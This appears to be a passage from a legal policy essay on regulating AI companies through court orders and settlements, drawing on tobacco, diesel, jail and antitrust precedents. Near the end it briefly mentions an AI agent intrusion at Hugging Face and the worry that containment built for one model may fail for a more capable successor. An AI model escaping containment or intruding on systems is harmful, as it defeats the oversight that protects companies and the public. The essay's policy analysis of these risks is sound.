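Regulation avoids both problems because the company has to meet the standard whether or not anyone sues. In Shavell's model, however, the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard based on the average. If a second developer could cause only $100 million of harm, it should spend $9 million. The regulator would make both developers spend about $70 million, which is too little for the first and far too much for the second. Shavell concludes that combining regulation with liability is usually best, because the regulator can set a lower minimum and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

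A court-written specification is a rule, so it works even if future victims never sue. The judge also writes it for one company after seeing that company's files, and so doesn't have to design it for an average company. This is an advantage for chatbot injuries, where OpenAI could easily pay for any single death but most people who are harmed won't sue, and some won't realize that the chatbot played a part.

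Court orders help much less with catastrophes. The first catastrophe might bankrupt the developer before any judge could write an order. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, concludes that direct regulation suits many serious health and environmental hazards, partly because the company might be unable to pay or never face a suit. He also considers whether companies or regulators know more about the risk. A developer usually knows its model best, but a government agency may have classified information about who is trying to build biological weapons, which a judge would rarely see.

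### Rules that nobody voted for

Viscusi (2002), in *Regulation through Litigation*, objects that plaintiffs use the threat of ruinous damages to make companies accept rules that get less public input than ordinary regulation. His main example is tobacco. To impose the marketing limits in the Master Settlement Agreement, an agency would have needed authority from a legislature and would have had to publish a proposal and take comments. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* (Viscusi and Hersch 2010) reports that a small group of attorneys general instead led secret negotiations. The settlement payments worked like a tax of about 33 cents a pack. New York and California each got 13 percent of the money, although New York had 15 percent of the smoking-related medical costs and California less than 9.

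Supporters of these settlements reply that legislatures had failed to act. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* says readers may be surprised that US law didn't already require most of what Meta agreed to. National Journal's *Guns and Tobacco* reported that in March 2000 the gunmaker Smith & Wesson likewise settled with several governments by accepting safety measures that had stalled in Congress. But gun owners boycotted the company, no other large manufacturer joined the settlement, and in 2005 Congress shielded gunmakers from most such suits.

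A legislature's failure to pass a bill may also be a decision. In 1997 and 1998 Congress considered a national tobacco deal. After lawmakers raised the payments and removed the companies' protection from lawsuits, the companies withdrew and the bill died. The attorneys general then made their own deal. In the diesel case, Congress had used the Clean Air Act to guarantee manufacturers at least three model years under each set of engine standards. Morriss and colleagues show that the settlement let the EPA get around this guarantee.

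Still, legislatures passed the consumer protection laws that the states are enforcing against Meta and OpenAI, and a court that finds a violation has to do something about it. The legitimacy objection is strongest against terms that have little to do with the violation, and it is stronger against settlements than against judgments. Biedscheid heard evidence in public and gave reasons that an appeals court can review. The Heritage Foundation's *Use and Abuse of Consent Decrees in Federal Rulemaking* warns that the public may have little recourse when a settlement goes beyond what a court could have ordered.

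Federal antitrust law offers a partial solution. Since 1974 the Justice Department has had to publish each proposed antitrust decree and take comments for 60 days, and a judge must then find that the decree serves the public interest. A similar rule for Meta's settlement would have let the adults affected by its age checks comment on it.

### Twelve releases in five years

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, a five-year court order would span about twelve releases. One five-month gap is a poor basis for a forecast, but even six releases would be a lot for one order to cover.

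A federal judge can change an order when continuing to apply it would be inequitable. In the leading case, *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the sheriff's office had agreed in a consent decree to build a new jail in Boston with single cells. In July 1989, while the jail was still under construction, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and must propose a revision suited to the new circumstances. Higher costs of compliance or unforeseen obstacles may be enough.

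*Rufo* is less helpful to an AI company than it looks. The Court added that a party ordinarily can't rely on events it actually anticipated when it signed the decree, and every AI company anticipates new models. *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell* (Goldfarb, 1997) reports that lower courts also disagreed about whether the flexible test applies outside public institutions. And the sheriff waited thirty months, or six releases at Anthropic's recent pace, for a Supreme Court ruling that sent the case back to the lower courts.

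Arizona was under court orders to spend more on teaching English to pupils who didn't speak it well. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the lower courts should have asked whether the state had fixed the problem some other way. An AI company could similarly argue that its new model no longer needs an old safeguard. But the majority was worried about federal judges controlling state budgets, which isn't a concern when the defendant is a company.

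Changing an order is slow, so its wording has to keep working when the company adopts new models. Rules about the service around the model do this best. A ban on notifications at night, for example, works the same way whatever model the company uses. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* that many of Biedscheid's rules are more rigid than the risk-based duties in the Kids Online Safety Act, but that rigidity does little harm in a rule about notifications.

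Rules that name a mechanism become obsolete when the mechanism is replaced. The order imagined for Larkfield's chatbot required a crisis line whenever Pip's distress filter flagged a message. If the next version of Pip handles distress without a separate filter, nothing will trigger the rule. A rule that set a permitted failure rate would still apply, but only if someone kept the test up to date. When the EPA changed its diesel test in 1979, it found little correlation between engines' results on the old test and the new one. Containment rules for agents face a different problem, because an environment that contained one model may not contain a more capable successor.

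### How far an order reaches

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect everyone. An order may go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If the mother suing Larkfield won an injunction in federal court, it might therefore cover only her son's account. Class actions can still protect large groups, and state courts follow their own rules.

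The Court accepted that some relief can't be limited to the person who sued. If a judge orders a man to turn down his music for one neighbor, the whole street benefits. An order to contain an AI agent also benefits people other than the plaintiff, but a company can comply with an order about a chatbot's settings by changing them only for the plaintiff's account.

Orders from different states don't necessarily conflict. Meta can apply a monthly cap in New Mexico and a daily limit in Oregon, as long as it knows where its users are. But Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and Iowa wants the company to delete data it obtained from Iowans. If both demands applied to the same conversation, OpenAI would have to violate one of them or persuade a judge to make an exception.

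Congress could remove such conflicts by overriding state AI laws, as the House and Senate drafts propose. The wording would determine whether the override also stopped lawsuits. A federal cigarette law barred states from imposing any advertising "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health. In *Cipollone* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this wording blocked some damages claims as well as state statutes, but it let fraud claims proceed. If Congress used similar wording for AI, the states' deception claims would probably have a better chance of surviving than claims that a chatbot's design is defective. An override might also let a company reopen an existing decree, since a change in the law is one of the grounds for doing so under *Rufo*.

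The First Amendment could limit these orders too. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and Judge Conway put off the question in the Garcia case. If it is protected, a state would need a strong justification for dictating what ChatGPT tells a suicidal user. A limit on notifications would be easier to defend, and a rule about a laboratory's internet connection hardly involves speech.

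A company can avoid the constitutional issue by consenting. Calvert cites the criticism that Meta agreed to changes that "the government could never legislate". Consent makes detailed rules possible, but it also lets a state use the threat of damages to obtain terms that the Constitution may stop it from ordering. Users have their own right to receive information, and they haven't consented to those terms.

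### Rules written for rivals

A company that helps write a standard can write it to burden its competitors. Under the tobacco settlement, states had to pass laws charging cigarette makers that hadn't joined. The charge applied even to new companies, which couldn't have deceived anyone before 1998, and a new company selling a safe cigarette would have paid the same per pack. Viscusi and Hersch call this a "competitive shield" and point out that neither new companies nor smokers took part in the negotiations. Morriss and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that new companies undercut the ones that had settled. The overall effect on competition may have been small, since Viscusi and Hersch found no evident change in the industry's concentration.

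Meta's settlement puts pressure on its rivals through the length of its terms as well as through money. According to Platformer, the two-hour limit and the night block expire after five years unless YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions.

An AI company could get a similar advantage from expensive testing. Suppose a full test consists of 3,000 long conversations, and two clinicians each spend half an hour grading every one. At $100 an hour, grading costs $300,000 per test, or $1.8 million for six tests a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a startup with ten employees might have to close. OpenAI might therefore welcome a strict standard if the states promised to require it of every company. States could instead require fewer conversations from companies with fewer users, accepting less certainty about products that can harm fewer people.

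### When a court-made rule is likely to work

The rules best suited to court orders are those that can be checked against a company's ordinary records, such as the deadline for reviewing abuse reports in New Mexico's decree covering Meta. The decree's requirement of a 5 percent improvement in detecting new abuse material is poorly suited, because Meta must first invent a way to measure it. An outsider checking compliance also needs access to the underlying data, as PwC's failure at Facebook showed.

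Political support strongly affects whether an order works and lasts. According to Sabel and Simon, Southern resistance stalled school desegregation orders until Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Between 1968 and 1972, the courts then dismantled segregation in schools attended by millions of children. Without such support, an order may be undone when the administration changes, as the Federal Trade Commission's Rytr order was.

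A rule for one company is more likely to succeed if users can't easily avoid it by switching to a competitor. Biedscheid worried that users would switch to avoid a rule on infinite scroll, but this concern didn't apply to stopping Instagram from recommending children to adult strangers, since children don't choose an app for that feature.

The Boston jail case is a reason for a decree to include a revision procedure, with a deadline shorter than the time between model releases. Finally, since courts usually act only after an injury, their rules are suited to dangers that leave time to respond after the first incident. The Hugging Face intrusion was serious, but both companies survived it, and Iowa and Idaho could ask for containment rules three months later. If an agent had instead helped someone start a pandemic, an order three months later would have come too late.
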